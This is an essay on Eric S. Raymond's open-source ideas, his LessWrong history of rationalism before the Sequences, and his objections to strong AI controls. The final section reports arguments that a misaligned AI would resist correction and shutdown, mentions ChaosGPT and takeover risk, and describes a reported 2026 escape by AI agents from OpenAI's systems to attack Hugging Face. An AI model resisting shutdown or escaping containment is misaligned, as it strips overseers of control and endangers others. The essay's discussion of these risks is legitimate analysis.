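# Eric S. Raymond on rationalism before LessWrong and on the risk from AI

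## Who Eric S. Raymond is and what he believed before he wrote about AI

Eric S. Raymond is an American programmer and essayist. He wrote *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the best-known argument that software gets better when anyone may read and change its source code. In 1998 he helped found the Open Source Initiative, which promoted that argument to businesses. He is also a libertarian who has long distrusted concentrated power. In 2021 he published a history on the web forum LessWrong of what people who wanted to think more clearly had read before the forum existed, and he has since argued there against strong controls on AI. He had formed most of the convictions behind the history and his arguments about AI by about 2000, many of them while writing software.

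According to Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, Raymond contributed code to projects including the Emacs text editor, the libpng image library and Python's standard library. He became better known for writing about programmers than for his own code. In 1990 he took over the Jargon File, a collection of slang that hackers had begun at Stanford in 1975. "Hacker" here means a skilled and enthusiastic programmer, not someone who breaks into computers. In *The Basement Interviews*, the journalist Richard Poynder (2006) calls him the self-elected "tribal historian and resident ethnographer" of the open-source world. Raymond's blog, Armed and Dangerous, is billed as covering "sex, software, politics, and firearms".

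### Two ways of building software

Raymond had worked on Unix and shared code for ten years when he came across Linux in early 1993, and he thought he knew how such software had to be built. He believed that small tools could grow by trial and error, but that programs above a certain complexity needed a central plan and a few experts working in isolation, who would release no test version before it was ready. He later called this the cathedral style.

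Linux broke the rule. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began it in 1991 as an operating system kernel, the core program on which all the others run. He sometimes released more than one new version a day and took contributions from all over the world. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond compared the result to "a great babbling bazaar of differing agendas and approaches". Its success needed explaining.

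Raymond's contrast between the cathedral and the bazaar is about how people organise the work, so a program can be a cathedral even if its licence lets everybody read the code. His abstract assigns the cathedral model to most of the commercial world, but his leading example comes from free software. He puts the core of Emacs and "most other GNU tools" among the cathedrals. GNU is the project that Richard Stallman started in 1983 to build a complete operating system that anyone could copy and alter, and the Free Software Foundation sponsors it. Anyone could read the code of these programs, but a small group built them and seldom released them. Around 1992, Raymond tried to get a large public archive of Emacs add-ons merged into the official library and ran into what he calls political trouble.

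In mid-1996 he got the chance to try Torvalds's method deliberately. He wanted a program to fetch his email from a remote server over a dial-up line, chose one called popclient, and took it over when he learned that its author, Carl Harris, had lost interest. He almost always released a new version within ten days of the last, and daily when work was intense. He added everyone who wrote to him about the program to a list of testers, which grew to nearly 300 people. He sent them chatty announcements, asked their opinion on design decisions and praised them when they sent corrections. The best idea came from a user, Harry Hochheiser, who sent rough code that handed fetched mail to the user's own machine as if it had just arrived over the network. Raymond saw that this made almost all the other delivery options unnecessary, removed them, and renamed the program fetchmail.

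Raymond drew a maxim from Linux and fetchmail and named it Linus's law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people test and work on a program, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Torvalds amended this, telling Raymond that the person who understands a fault is usually not the one who found it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge.

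The standard doctrine was that having more developers hurts a software project. Fred Brooks had observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The work done by N developers rises only in proportion to N, but there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may misunderstand each other, or 5,253 pairs for 103 people. Raymond replies that this formula assumes everybody talks to everybody. In a typical open-source project, one to three core developers do the coordinating, and the others send in reports and corrections without much contact with each other. Three core developers and a hundred outsiders then need at most 303 lines of communication.

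Having many testers also makes it easier to find the cause of a bug. Testers with the source code can point to the faulty line instead of only describing symptoms. A subtle bug often has several symptoms, and nobody can tell beforehand which will be easiest to trace to the cause. One expert who tries them in turn may well start with the hardest. If many people start from different symptoms, somebody will probably pick an easy one, and frequent releases let the others stop as soon as the fix appears.

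Raymond gives no formula, but simple probability illustrates the claim. If each tester has a 1 percent chance of finding a given fault, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 testers finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This result depends heavily on the independence, and on whether people actually look. Three hundred testers with the same habits and equipment are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

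Raymond's evidence for the theory is thin. Fetchmail was a small program, he was testing his own theory, and nobody ran a cathedral-style fetchmail project for comparison. He also argues that if the law were false, Linux should have collapsed under its hidden faults, but this overlooks the possibility that a few very good gatekeepers kept it working.

A better test came from GCC, the GNU project's compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). In August 1997 programmers who thought GCC was stagnating started a rival version, EGCS, from the same code and deliberately ran it on bazaar lines. Within months it had more features than GCC, and many users found even its test versions more reliable than the official release. In April 1999 the Free Software Foundation handed GCC over to the EGCS team. Raymond considers this about as close to a controlled experiment as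 one could get. That seems roughly fair, although people who break away from a stagnating project are likely to be its most energetic members, whatever method they adopt. By 2000 Raymond himself had come to suspect that letting contributors choose their own work and releasing without deadlines mattered as much as openness.

He limited the claim to testing and improving programs. A bazaar can hardly start one, because contributors need something that already runs. He thinks original ideas come from individuals, and that a group can at most recognise and refine them.

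### Open source and libertarian politics

In January 1998 Netscape, which was losing the browser market to Microsoft, announced that it would give away its browser's source code. Its chief technology officer wrote to Raymond that his writings had been "fundamental inspirations to our decision", and Raymond helped the company design its licence. In February he and others founded the Open Source Initiative. He was its president until 2005, as he records in *Resume of Eric Steven Raymond*.

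The new name, "open source", was part of the plan. Stallman presented free software as a moral issue, and Poynder reports that Raymond feared moralising would put off large companies that might listen to an argument about efficiency. Raymond changed "free software" to "open source" in his essay on 9 February 1998, according to its revision history. The split ended his friendship with Stallman.

Netscape's Mozilla project took two and a half years to produce a browser fit for daily use. It attracted less outside help than its founders had hoped, partly because for more than a year nobody could build the program without a licence for another company's library. Raymond conceded in 2000 that the project had been "only a qualified success".

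Unlike Stallman, Raymond does not think it wrong to keep source code secret, and he never asks anyone to forbid it. He predicts that closed firms will lose because they cannot match the skilled hours that an open community puts into a problem. This prediction reflects his general view of order. He likens the Linux world to a free market or an ecology, where people pursuing their own ends produce a "self-correcting spontaneous order" more efficient than any central plan could have achieved. Programmers work for reputation among their peers, and a good project leader gives them credit. Command does not work on volunteers, because they can always leave. Raymond quotes the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, who said that command and discipline work admirably in a military parade but are worth nothing where success depends on many people's willing effort.

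Raymond held these views about politics before he applied them to software. He told Poynder that his Catholic schooling had made him an anti-authoritarian. Poynder describes him as a self-styled market anarchist who believes that citizens may carry guns to protect themselves from their government. Market anarchists, roughly, would leave to markets and voluntary agreement even the tasks that most libertarians leave to the state. In a comment that LessWrong has collected under *All of Eric Raymond's Comments + Replies*, Raymond attributes his fame to applying anthropology, evolutionary psychology and "libertarian economics" to software engineering. Because he started with those economic views, the success of Linux supports his politics less than it would if he had come to software without a view. Mistakes in software also do little damage, which may not be true of other technologies. Raymond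 himself says that with frequent releases there is less to lose if an occasional botch gets out.

Some users asked Raymond to make fetchmail encrypt the passwords it stored. He refused, because anyone with permission to read the password file could run fetchmail as the file's owner anyway, or copy the decoder from the published source code. Encryption would have given a false sense of security to people who had not thought hard about it.

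In the other episode, a LessWrong discussion about running online communities, Raymond argued that they should reject "safety" as a goal. He wrote that a community that adopts it runs a very high risk of handing control to whoever makes the most insistent show of being offended. Another commenter answered that safety from ideas differs from safety from personal attack, and that without the latter a forum sinks to the level of its worst users. Raymond accepted the distinction but replied that people hostile to freedom deliberately stretch the meaning of "attack" to cover ideas they dislike. He takes much the same approach in his later objections to AI regulation, where he looks first at who would get to define the danger.

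### Contact with the rationalists

LessWrong, where that exchange took place, is a forum for people who want to reason better and who worry about AI. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgement that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor to the blog, wrote most of the Sequences there, a long series of essays on how to fit one's beliefs to the evidence and how minds fail to do so. He then spun off LessWrong in 2009, according to Asterisk's *rat traps*. The people who gathered around it are known as rationalists.

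Yudkowsky was interested in AI before he wrote the essays, and had co-founded a research institute on the subject in 2000. His worry is roughly that people will probably build machines more capable than themselves, since human brains prove that matter can think and nothing suggests that they are the best thinkers matter can form. Such a machine will pursue whatever goals its makers' methods happen to give it, and nobody knows how to make those goals reliably match human wishes. A machine with the wrong goals has a reason to resist correction, since a shutdown would keep it from reaching them. If it is also cleverer than the people correcting it, they may not get another chance to do so. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly because he had found that people needed better habits of thought before they could weigh such an argument.

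Raymond was in touch with Yudkowsky before the Sequences existed. In *Rationalism before the Sequences*, Raymond (2021) recalls that they knew each other through an email list, which he does not name. He says he forgot their exchanges entirely and found them again only while researching the essay.

One candidate is the Extropians list. Yudkowsky (1999) lamented the loss of its early archives in a post there, *Re: Nextropians*. Extropians hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, and the principles reproduced in *Re: The Extropian Principles* include the search for greater intelligence and an indefinite lifespan. One member, quoted by Molloy (2000) in *Re: Are Extropians Libertarian?*, remarks that many outsiders took them for libertarians. Another candidate is SL4, a list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival, which opened in February 2000. Either list would fit,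 but no evidence favors one over the other, and similar politics are no reason to call Raymond an Extropian.

In 2005 Yudkowsky sent Raymond a book manuscript to review, which covered some of the topics of the later Sequences. Raymond does not say what he thought of it at the time, only that Yudkowsky's writing a few years later was stronger and more individual. The source for all this is Raymond's memory, though he thanks Yudkowsky, who could have contradicted him, for help with the 2021 essay. Raymond does not exaggerate the connection. He told LessWrong's readers that he had not followed the site very closely and had simply known some of its key people for a while.

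In *Dancing With The Gods*, Raymond (1995) describes renouncing religion at twelve, feeling as a student that the god Pan acted through him when he played the flute, and later becoming a priest in Wicca, a modern pagan religion. He rejects every supernatural explanation. He argues that the gods are patterns in the human mind, which people share because their brains share a design, and that ritual reaches parts of the mind that do not respond to clinical language. He invites sceptics to restate all of this as psychology, and replies, "Fine. You've explained it. Correctly, even. But you can't do it!"

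In his comments on LessWrong, Raymond says that he meant this as a rationalist essay in the strictest sense of Yudkowsky's movement, written seven years before the movement began. (The page is dated 10 July 1995, which would make it eleven years before Overcoming Bias.) The description is half convincing. He keeps the experience and gives up any claim about physics or history that it cannot support, as a rationalist would ask. But he also asserts that magical healing works because the body responds to the mind, and that divination works because people perceive things without noticing. He supports these claims with stories, although they could be tested.

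The essay is more useful as a historical document. In it Raymond credits his respect for evidence partly to General Semantics, a system Alfred Korzybski published in 1933 to help people avoid confusing words with things. He also praises Zen Buddhism for stripping away illusions. Both are again main themes in his 2021 history. He had named them in print a decade before the Sequences, so he cannot have first found them in Yudkowsky's writing and then projected them onto his own youth.

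## What rationalists read before the Sequences, and how far LessWrong agreed

In *Rationalism before the Sequences*, Raymond argues that people trying to think more clearly before Yudkowsky's essays mostly worked alone and mostly found the same few things. He discusses four of them: General Semantics, analytic philosophy, science fiction and Zen Buddhism. Raymond is about twenty years older than Yudkowsky and had read many of the same books before Yudkowsky could read. When Raymond came across "The Twelve Virtues of Rationality", a short early essay by Yudkowsky, much of it seemed to him to allude to books he knew very well.

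Raymond claims that he and Yudkowsky drew on a common background, and that others did too. He does not claim to have discovered "where Eliezer got his ideas", and says that reading the history that way would be "stupidly reductive". He relies on his own memory, Yudkowsky's published remarks about his reading, and an email conversation between them. He also showed a draft to Nancy Lebovitz, a former LessWrong moderator, who told him it was "full of stuff I knew already". Lebovitz had known him since the 1970s, so she is not a very independent witness. Raymond guesses that there were dozens of others on the same path, possibly hundreds, but nobody has counted them.

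### General Semantics

Raymond thought General Semantics was usually the most powerful non-fiction tool these people had. Korzybski, a Polish-born engineer, expressed its warning against confusing words with things in his best-known maxim, that the map is not the territory. Someone who watches an event notices only part of it, puts only part of that into words, and then draws conclusions from the words. Korzybski called this abstracting and wanted people to stay aware of what they had left out at each step.

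A follower of Korzybski who heard "Smith is a liar" would ask what the speaker had observed, and might end up with "On Monday Smith told me he had posted the cheque, but the postmark is from Thursday." The first sentence treats lying as part of Smith's permanent nature. It encourages the listener to disbelieve whatever Smith says next, on any subject, and no particular fact would refute it. The second sentence makes two claims that anyone can check. It leaves open whether Smith knew he was wrong (he may have given the envelope to somebody who forgot it) and whether he does this often. If he does, the speaker can say that four of Smith's last five promises about money proved false, which is more useful than "liar" to someone deciding whether to lend him money.

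Raymond's summary of the system includes the advice to avoid the verb "to be", which is broader than what Korzybski taught. In *Science and Sanity* (1933), Korzybski objected to two uses of the verb, the "is" of identity ("Smith is a liar") and the "is" of predication ("the rose is red"), but he did not object to "Smith is coming". The general ban came from his student D. David Bourland, who in 1965 proposed E-Prime, a version of English without any form of "to be". Korzybski's narrower advice is better, because a sentence can overgeneralize without the verb ("Smith lies all the time") or use it harmlessly ("Smith is in the kitchen").

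Raymond also says he learned that the geometry of the real world is non-Euclidean and its logic non-Aristotelian. Korzybski took this comparison from physics. Euclid's geometry works for a field or a house but fails for space around very heavy bodies, and Korzybski thought either/or logic fails similarly where things come in degrees. Measurements support the claim about geometry, but the claim about logic is more a recommendation to think in degrees than a discovery about the world.

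Raymond came across these ideas in the 1970s, when his grandfather gave him Wendell Johnson's introduction, *People in Quandaries*. He says it was the first usable advice on reasoning he had found. He does not want rationalists to study Korzybski's system now, though. He thinks some of Korzybski's ideas have aged badly and calls *Science and Sanity* "an endless slog through mud" with occasional flashes of brilliance. He had thought he might have to rewrite the system for modern readers himself, until he found that Yudkowsky had already done most of that work.

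The evidence that Yudkowsky knew General Semantics is stronger than the evidence for most of the other sources. "Twelve Virtues" has a line about making one's map reflect the territory, and Raymond reports that Yudkowsky has said plainly how much the system affected him. A commenter on the essay added that Korzybski had a worry similar to LessWrong's about human survival. In *Manhood of Humanity* (1921), Korzybski warned that technology was advancing much faster than people's understanding of how to govern themselves, and he blamed the gap for wars and revolutions.

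### Philosophy, fiction and Zen

Raymond mainly has in mind the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and W. V. Quine. Peirce argued in "How To Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878) that our idea of a thing is our idea of its practical effects. To call a stone hard, for example, is to say that most other substances will not scratch it. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that observations confirm or refute statements as a group rather than one at a time, so a surprising result leaves some choice about which statements to give up. Raymond learned from this tradition to suspect a fault in the language before declaring the world mysterious, and to regard a belief as true if it predicts what people will observe.

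Yudkowsky told Raymond that he had read neither paper and had picked up the ideas second-hand. Raymond replies that they were "in the air" for every aspiring rationalist of the century. That may be so, but the claim is hard to test, because no evidence about what anyone had read would count against it. Raymond also thinks the gap in Yudkowsky's reading did some damage. In a comment, he says that Yudkowsky reaches a theory of confirmation based on prediction, but with more effort than he would have needed if he had understood Peirce. Raymond calls this a minor flaw.

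Philosophy is also why Raymond did not call himself a rationalist at the time. To a philosopher, the word suggests someone who trusts deduction over observation, and Raymond considers Yudkowsky's followers sceptical empiricists.

Science fiction made Raymond want to use the methods he had learned from the other books. His main example is Robert Heinlein's "Gulf", which the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* ran in late 1949. In the story, a spy stumbles on a secret group who call themselves Homo Novis (new man). They are ordinary human beings, not mutants, who have worked together to make themselves more reliably intelligent, partly by means of an invented language built for speed and precision. They expect members to keep thinking clearly when tired, hungry, cold or under fire. They also care about character, and the spy unknowingly passes one of their tests by helping to gentle a horse.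 Raymond read the story in about 1971 and wanted both to be Homo Novis and to deserve it. He says the story changed the direction of his life.

Yudkowsky acknowledges "Gulf" as an influence but told Raymond that he had been more excited by A. E. van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*. "Null-A" stands for "non-Aristotelian", and the novel's hero has trained in a version of Korzybski's General Semantics. So Raymond and Yudkowsky both met General Semantics in fiction as well as in textbooks.

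One LessWrong member did not recognise himself in Homo Novis. He thought the key skill was knowing which surroundings make you irrational and avoiding them, and gave social media as his own example. Someone replied that a fighter should be able to fight on bad ground even if he wouldn't choose it. Both can be right, but a person with limited effort has to decide which skill to practise, and avoiding Twitter is much easier than learning to reason well in hostile surroundings.

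Raymond also suggests that his success with open source was no coincidence, because people who work on their thinking for long enough tend to get ahead of those who don't. He offers no comparison with the many people who read Korzybski and Heinlein and did not change an industry. Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's best-known writers, argued there in 2009 that studying rationality had not made its members noticeably more successful.

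The claim about Zen is the vaguest. Raymond says that Zen rhetoric and meditation "program the brain for epistemic skepticism", so that a person feels the difference between map and territory instead of just knowing about it. He finds it remarkable that this works in English, without the religion. As an example, he cites a line from Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues": "If you speak overmuch of the Way you will not attain it." On Raymond's reading, Yudkowsky borrows the Zen idea that talking about enlightenment drives it away to say that rationality lies in how a mind handles evidence, not in how much a person can say about rationality. When a commenter doubted that Zen was a central theme of the Sequences, Raymond agreed that it was only a "recurring rhetorical device".

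That much seems right, and anyone can check it by reading "Twelve Virtues". But Raymond cites no test of whether the device makes readers more sceptical, and a paradox can just as easily leave them with a pleasant feeling of depth. His history is also a little careless. He credits Buddhists with more than three thousand years of practice, but Buddhism is about 2,500 years old. He also treats Korzybski's phrase "silence on the objective level" as a sign that Korzybski had noticed Zen, but Korzybski thought that words always leave things out and could have arrived at the phrase from that idea alone.

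### The reading list

Raymond ends the essay with a list of 26 works and puts an asterisk beside the 18 that Yudkowsky explicitly reports having read. The overlap is large, but Raymond compiled his list after seeing Yudkowsky's own lists of books. He says he laughed when he read those lists because they contained nearly all of the two dozen or so sources he had expected. That would be good evidence if he had written down his expectations beforehand, but he does not say that he did.

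The pattern of the asterisks is more informative than the number.

| Kind of work | On the list | Yudkowsky reports reading |
|---|---|---|
| General Semantics | Korzybski, Chase, Hayakawa, Johnson | Hayakawa |
| Philosophy | Peirce, Russell, Quine | none |
| Novels and stories on training the mind, or close to it | van Vogt, Heinlein (two), Stiegler, Zindell, W. J. Williams | all six |
| Evolution and probability | G. Williams, Tooby and Cosmides, Wright, Pearl, Jaynes | all five |

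Korzybski's book has no asterisk, while S. I. Hayakawa's *Language in Thought and Action*, a popular textbook based on it, has one. A missing asterisk does not prove that Yudkowsky had not read a book, but he confirmed that he had not read Peirce or Quine. He most likely got much of the older material from popularisers and novelists.

The five works on evolution and probability are more awkward for Raymond, because they belong to none of his four topics. Ben Pace, a LessWrong moderator, had pointed him to a comment in which Yudkowsky recommended books on rationality. Those that stood out were E. T. Jaynes on probability theory, Judea Pearl on probabilistic reasoning, and the papers of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on errors of judgement. Raymond accepts that probability theory influenced Yudkowsky more, while analytic philosophy influenced Raymond himself more. He was only then reading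 Jaynes. His essay mentions early research on biases as one of the pieces he had to work with, but barely covers probability, the part of the Sequences that Korzybski could least have supplied.

He also left out the books that got Yudkowsky interested in the future of technology. A commenter named two of them, K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*. Raymond replied that both had been on the list until he narrowed it to works about training in rationality. So the essay covers the origins of some of LessWrong's habits of thought, but barely covers why its members worry about AI.

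### The argument over unobservable galaxies

Yudkowsky endorsed the history in the comments and called it "well-informed and well-applied", but he objected to what Raymond had written about truth and prediction. He took it for verificationism, the doctrine that a statement means something only if some observation could count for or against it, and said that he rejects that doctrine. He had already argued against it in *No Logical Positivist I*, published on 4 August 2008, where he imagined a chocolate cake that forms by chance at the centre of the Sun and dissolves almost at once. No experiment could settle whether this had happened, but he thought the claim that it had was meaningful and almost certainly false.

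This time Yudkowsky's example was distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries them over a horizon, and no light they give off after that will ever reach Earth. The claim that they go on existing therefore predicts nothing anyone will see, but Yudkowsky thinks it is meaningful and true.

Raymond answered that the claim "trivially unpacks" into a conditional: if we could observe beyond the horizon, we would find signs of the galaxies. He then quoted Yudkowsky's own *The Useful Idea of Truth* against him. Yudkowsky had written there that any meaningful belief has a truth-condition, some way reality can be that makes it true. Sally's belief that her marble is in the basket, for example, is true when the marble is in the basket. Raymond thought that such a truth-condition was just a set of possible observations. He called this view predictivism, credited it to Peirce's 1878 paper,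 and challenged Yudkowsky to name a meaningful claim it did not cover.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody anticipates an observation that would break the laws of physics. He compared the galaxies to the other worlds of quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement with two possible outcomes has both, each in its own world, and observers in one world cannot see the other. According to Quanta Magazine (2018), the other world follows from the assumption that the path an electron did not seem to take is also real, and is not a prediction in the usual scientific sense. Some critics call such worlds meaningless because nobody can observe them, and Yudkowsky thinks these critics would be right if predictivism were correct. Telling them that we could see the other worlds if we had some way of looking outside our own would not help, because that answer already assumes there is something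 there to see.

Raymond did not accept the parallel. He said a statement needs a truth-condition, but nobody needs the means to test it. Bertrand Russell's teapot is either in orbit between Earth and Mars or it isn't, even if nobody has a telescope good enough to check. Raymond could describe a test for the galaxies, which was to travel 13 billion light-years, faster than light, and see whether the sky on the side away from Earth is empty, but he had no idea what the observation would be like for quantum worlds. Yudkowsky asked what made one impossible journey better than another, apart from being easier to picture. Raymond mentioned the Alcubierre solution, an arrangement of space and time that fits Einstein's equations and would carry a ship faster than light. He said physics has nothing similar for crossing between quantum worlds, but then called this a distraction. His main answer was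 that a predictivist may imagine breaking any physical law, provided he can say what he would then experience.

Raymond is right that a statement can mean something without a working test, and he reasonably asks what we would experience if we could run one. But he gives up too early on answering that question for quantum worlds. A visitor to one would presumably see an ordinary laboratory in which the needle had swung the other way. Many-worlds is also partly testable, because rival theories in which large objects make the alternatives collapse into one predict different results for delicate enough experiments.

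Yudkowsky has the better argument on the main point. To work out what a traveller beyond the horizon would see, we must first suppose that the galaxies are there, or that they are not, so that supposition must already mean something. Another commenter noticed a related problem. If the answer depends on loopholes in the light-speed limit, then the galaxies would seem not to exist for a person who knew for certain that there were no loopholes. Raymond's main answer avoids this problem because it lets him imagine journeys that physics forbids. But that leaves little difference between his view and the plain one that a statement is true if the world is as it describes, which is roughly what Yudkowsky believes.

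Peirce supports Raymond less than Raymond supposes. In his 1878 paper, Peirce considers a diamond that forms inside a cotton cushion and burns up before anyone presses on it. He says that calling it soft would not be false, only an odd way of speaking. He took this back in 1905 and insisted that what *would* have happened is a real fact about the stone. Raymond's predictivism matches this later view. Quine's paper arguably suits Yudkowsky better, although he had not read it. If statements are tested against experience together, the success of cosmology as a whole can justify belief in the distant galaxies, and a special law that deleted them at the horizon would complicate the theory for no gain.

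### What the forum made of it

Some of the disagreement came before the essay, when Raymond first asked whether LessWrong would like a history of this kind. A commenter thought it should cover movements that were keen on science but outside the universities, talked mostly among themselves in their own jargon, and had a charismatic leader and a few tricks that were supposed to solve nearly everything. On that definition, he said, Raymond would have to include the followers of the physicist David Deutsch, whose *The Fabric of Reality* came out in the 1990s. Raymond replied that he had been listening for interesting rationality training since about 1975 and had never heard that Deutsch had a movement, which he took as good evidence that its impact was very low. This is some evidence about the circles Raymond moved in, but weaker evidence about Deutsch's influence. The commenter had also pointed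 out that LessWrong borrowed its case for many-worlds from Deutsch.

Raymond also disputed the unflattering description. He thought LessWrong communicates with outsiders much better than Korzybski's followers did, and he doubted that it has required reading, since he had not finished the Sequences himself.

A commenter who had also been a rationalist before Yudkowsky said that science fiction was the only one of the four sources he shared. His parents had brought him up on the 18th-century rationalism of Adam Smith and David Hume, so he had never needed to piece together a method. This one case suggests that the four sources describe a common route to rationalism but not the only one, and Raymond himself says that other stories could be told.

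LessWrong's members later voted on the essay in the forum's annual review, which judges posts at least a year after publication. LessWrong's reason for the delay, quoted in *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review*, is that by then the excitement has faded but people still remember how an idea affected them. Members nominate posts, review them, and then vote on those with at least one review. For 2021 they nominated 452 posts and reviewed 149, and 238 people voted, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. Raymond's essay came sixth, listed as number 5 because the ranking starts from zero.

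Raymond's essay also won a $600 prize, as one of eight posts in the silver group. Two posts that stood out earned $800 each. Raemon, the LessWrong team member who chose the awards, explains in *Prizes for the 2021 Review* that he ranked posts mainly by a score in which long-standing users with many upvotes counted three times as much as others. Voters were judging how valuable the essay was to them, and few could check its historical claims, so Yudkowsky's endorsement is better evidence of its accuracy than the ranking is.

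One reviewer, A Ray, said little about the history but loved the citations. He complained that LessWrong links mostly to itself and to other blogs, and said he had started or skimmed at least a dozen of the books on Raymond's list. Another reviewer thought the essay was a useful corrective for readers of the Sequences who are tempted to think "we are the only sane people". He wrote that these readers had predecessors and probably have intellectual relatives they have never met.

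## Why Raymond fears AI control more than AI

Raymond discussed the risk from AI on LessWrong some time after he wrote his history, in two comments totaling four sentences. He gives no probability of disaster and proposes no policy, which leaves very little evidence of his position. One of the replies discusses OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, so the exchange took place after that.

### Two comments and a reply

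In the first comment, Raymond concedes that the hopeful outcome under discussion only "might" happen. He says nothing guarantees a happy ending, so the best we can do is steer away from futures we already know we don't want. His example is "a grinding totalitarianism" whose rulers justify it by saying "We're saving you from the looming threat of killer AIs!"

In the second comment, Raymond replied to someone who had written that "at least with the current system" corporations can test models before release, apparently defending closed development against the alternative of publishing everything. Raymond said the history of proprietary software gives no confidence that companies will test adequately, or even at all. He argued that time to market almost always wins over quality, and he saw no reason to expect that to change just because some people have strong opinions about AI risk.

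He had described a similar mechanism in a comment about supply chains. He wrote that competition removes reserves against disruption because they look like waste and investors prefer companies that cut them. Just-in-time delivery spread after managers began to see a warehouse full of parts as an expense. A long testing period is a similar expense, though Raymond does not make the comparison.

Someone replied that OpenAI seemed to have held GPT-4 back for several months and brought in outside experts to evaluate the risks, including ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI said it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on the model. It waited partly because it feared setting off a race in which safety standards would fall, and it hired forecasters to predict how the timing and style of the launch would affect that race.

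GPT-4 is a good counterexample to "or even at all" but a weaker one to "adequately". ARC Evals never had access to the final version of the model. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the racing, but OpenAI went ahead anyway. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, a month before the launch, and some users got insults and threats from it. OpenAI was also ahead of its rivals at the time, so its patience is weak evidence of what a company does when a competitor is about to overtake it.

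### What he leaves open

Raymond does not deny in either comment that AI could be dangerous. When a LessWrong user invited him to a conference, he declined because he was recovering from major surgery, but he wrote that he could "add some value to the conversation about X-risks" and asked to hear about future events. X-risks, or existential risks, are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They include engineered pandemics as well as AI, so his reply is only weak evidence of his views on AI in particular. Still, it suggests that he doubts the remedy more than the importance of the subject.

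Some years earlier, in a blog post linked on the forum in *[Link] Eric S. Raymond—Me and Less Wrong*, he had called himself "a fellow-traveler and ally" of LessWrong's culture but not really part of it. Readers argued about why he did not work on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's early name for AI with goals that are safe for people. One thought Yudkowsky obviously couldn't solve the problem alone, and that anybody who accepted the threat should want far more resources spent on it. Others answered that people have different talents and can reasonably work on what suits them. If they are right, Raymond's decision not to work on Friendly AI is weak evidence about whether he thinks the threat is real.

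His remarks on politics better explain why he worries so much about tyranny. In a discussion of an imaginary rationalist in Stalin's Russia, Raymond objected to calling the man "paranoid", because the man correctly believes that something like a conspiracy is out to subjugate and destroy him. Raymond added that living in the United States since about 2014 had felt similar in kind, "if not yet in degree". A person who feels that way will naturally expect officials to abuse any new power they get. Ben Pace replied that someone who constantly watches for plots, even with good reason, will see many that aren't there. The same is presumably true of someone who constantly watches for dangerous machines.

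### The case for accepting some control

Raymond's advice to avoid futures that we know we don't want does not settle much by itself, because we also know that we don't want a machine to kill us. To choose between the two dangers, we need some idea of how likely each is and how bad it would be.

People who favor strong controls think extinction would be far worse than tyranny, because tyranny can end, as Soviet rule did after 74 years, while extinction is permanent. Someone who considers extinction ten times as bad as tyranny would accept a law that cuts the chance of extinction by two percentage points unless it raises the chance of tyranny by more than twenty points. Yudkowsky has applied this logic even to nuclear war. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, quotes him as saying that diplomats should prioritize preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange.

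The calculation depends on tyrannies ending. Past rulers needed soldiers and informers, who could change sides. Rulers who could use AI for surveillance and fighting instead might stay in power indefinitely, and tyranny would then be much more than a tenth as bad as extinction.

Supporters of control also argue that spreading the technology around would not make it safe. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), from Alexander's earlier blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a Dr. Good who discovers the principles of AI and waits to build one until he has done the safety work. But he publishes his findings, and Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and switches the machine on, so openness risks letting the most careless person in the world decide when AI is built.

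Malicious users make the danger worse. *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world* discusses philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon at home from a battery and two pieces of glass. Bostrom thinks that civilization would not survive this by default, since some people would use the weapon. The post applies the idea to AI that does exactly what its users ask. Its example is ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody ordered in 2023 to destroy humanity, although it ran on OpenAI's closed models, not a freely downloadable one. One commenter thought that if everyone had a button that could end all life, someone would press it within a few hours.

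Under Linus's law, a crowd is good at finding bugs because only one person has to succeed. The same arithmetic makes a crowd bad at keeping the button unpressed. If a million people have the button, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it, the probability that somebody does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

This argument assumes that one user could do irreparable harm before anybody stopped them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* doubts that freely downloadable models would add much to the danger of an AI takeover, because the best ones are about six months behind closed models. It adds that the big companies do not yet know how to align their own models. The post about Bostrom's weapon recommends better defences, including cybersecurity. But Bostrom himself made the connection Raymond draws between fear of extinction and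 total surveillance. In 2019 he thought that a world with such a weapon would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, and he sketched a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones.

### How likely loss of control is

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's systems and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport blames the experimenters. He says OpenAI took a kind of agent that millions of software developers use every day with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran it with poor containment.

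If that is right, the attack is weaker evidence that AI agents in general tend to escape. It is still evidence that a leading company could not, or did not, contain its own experiment, and a more capable system would presumably be harder to contain. An attack on a website is also far less serious than human extinction, so the incident should raise anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction, but by less than it raises their estimate of the risk of serious accidents, which should go up a lot.

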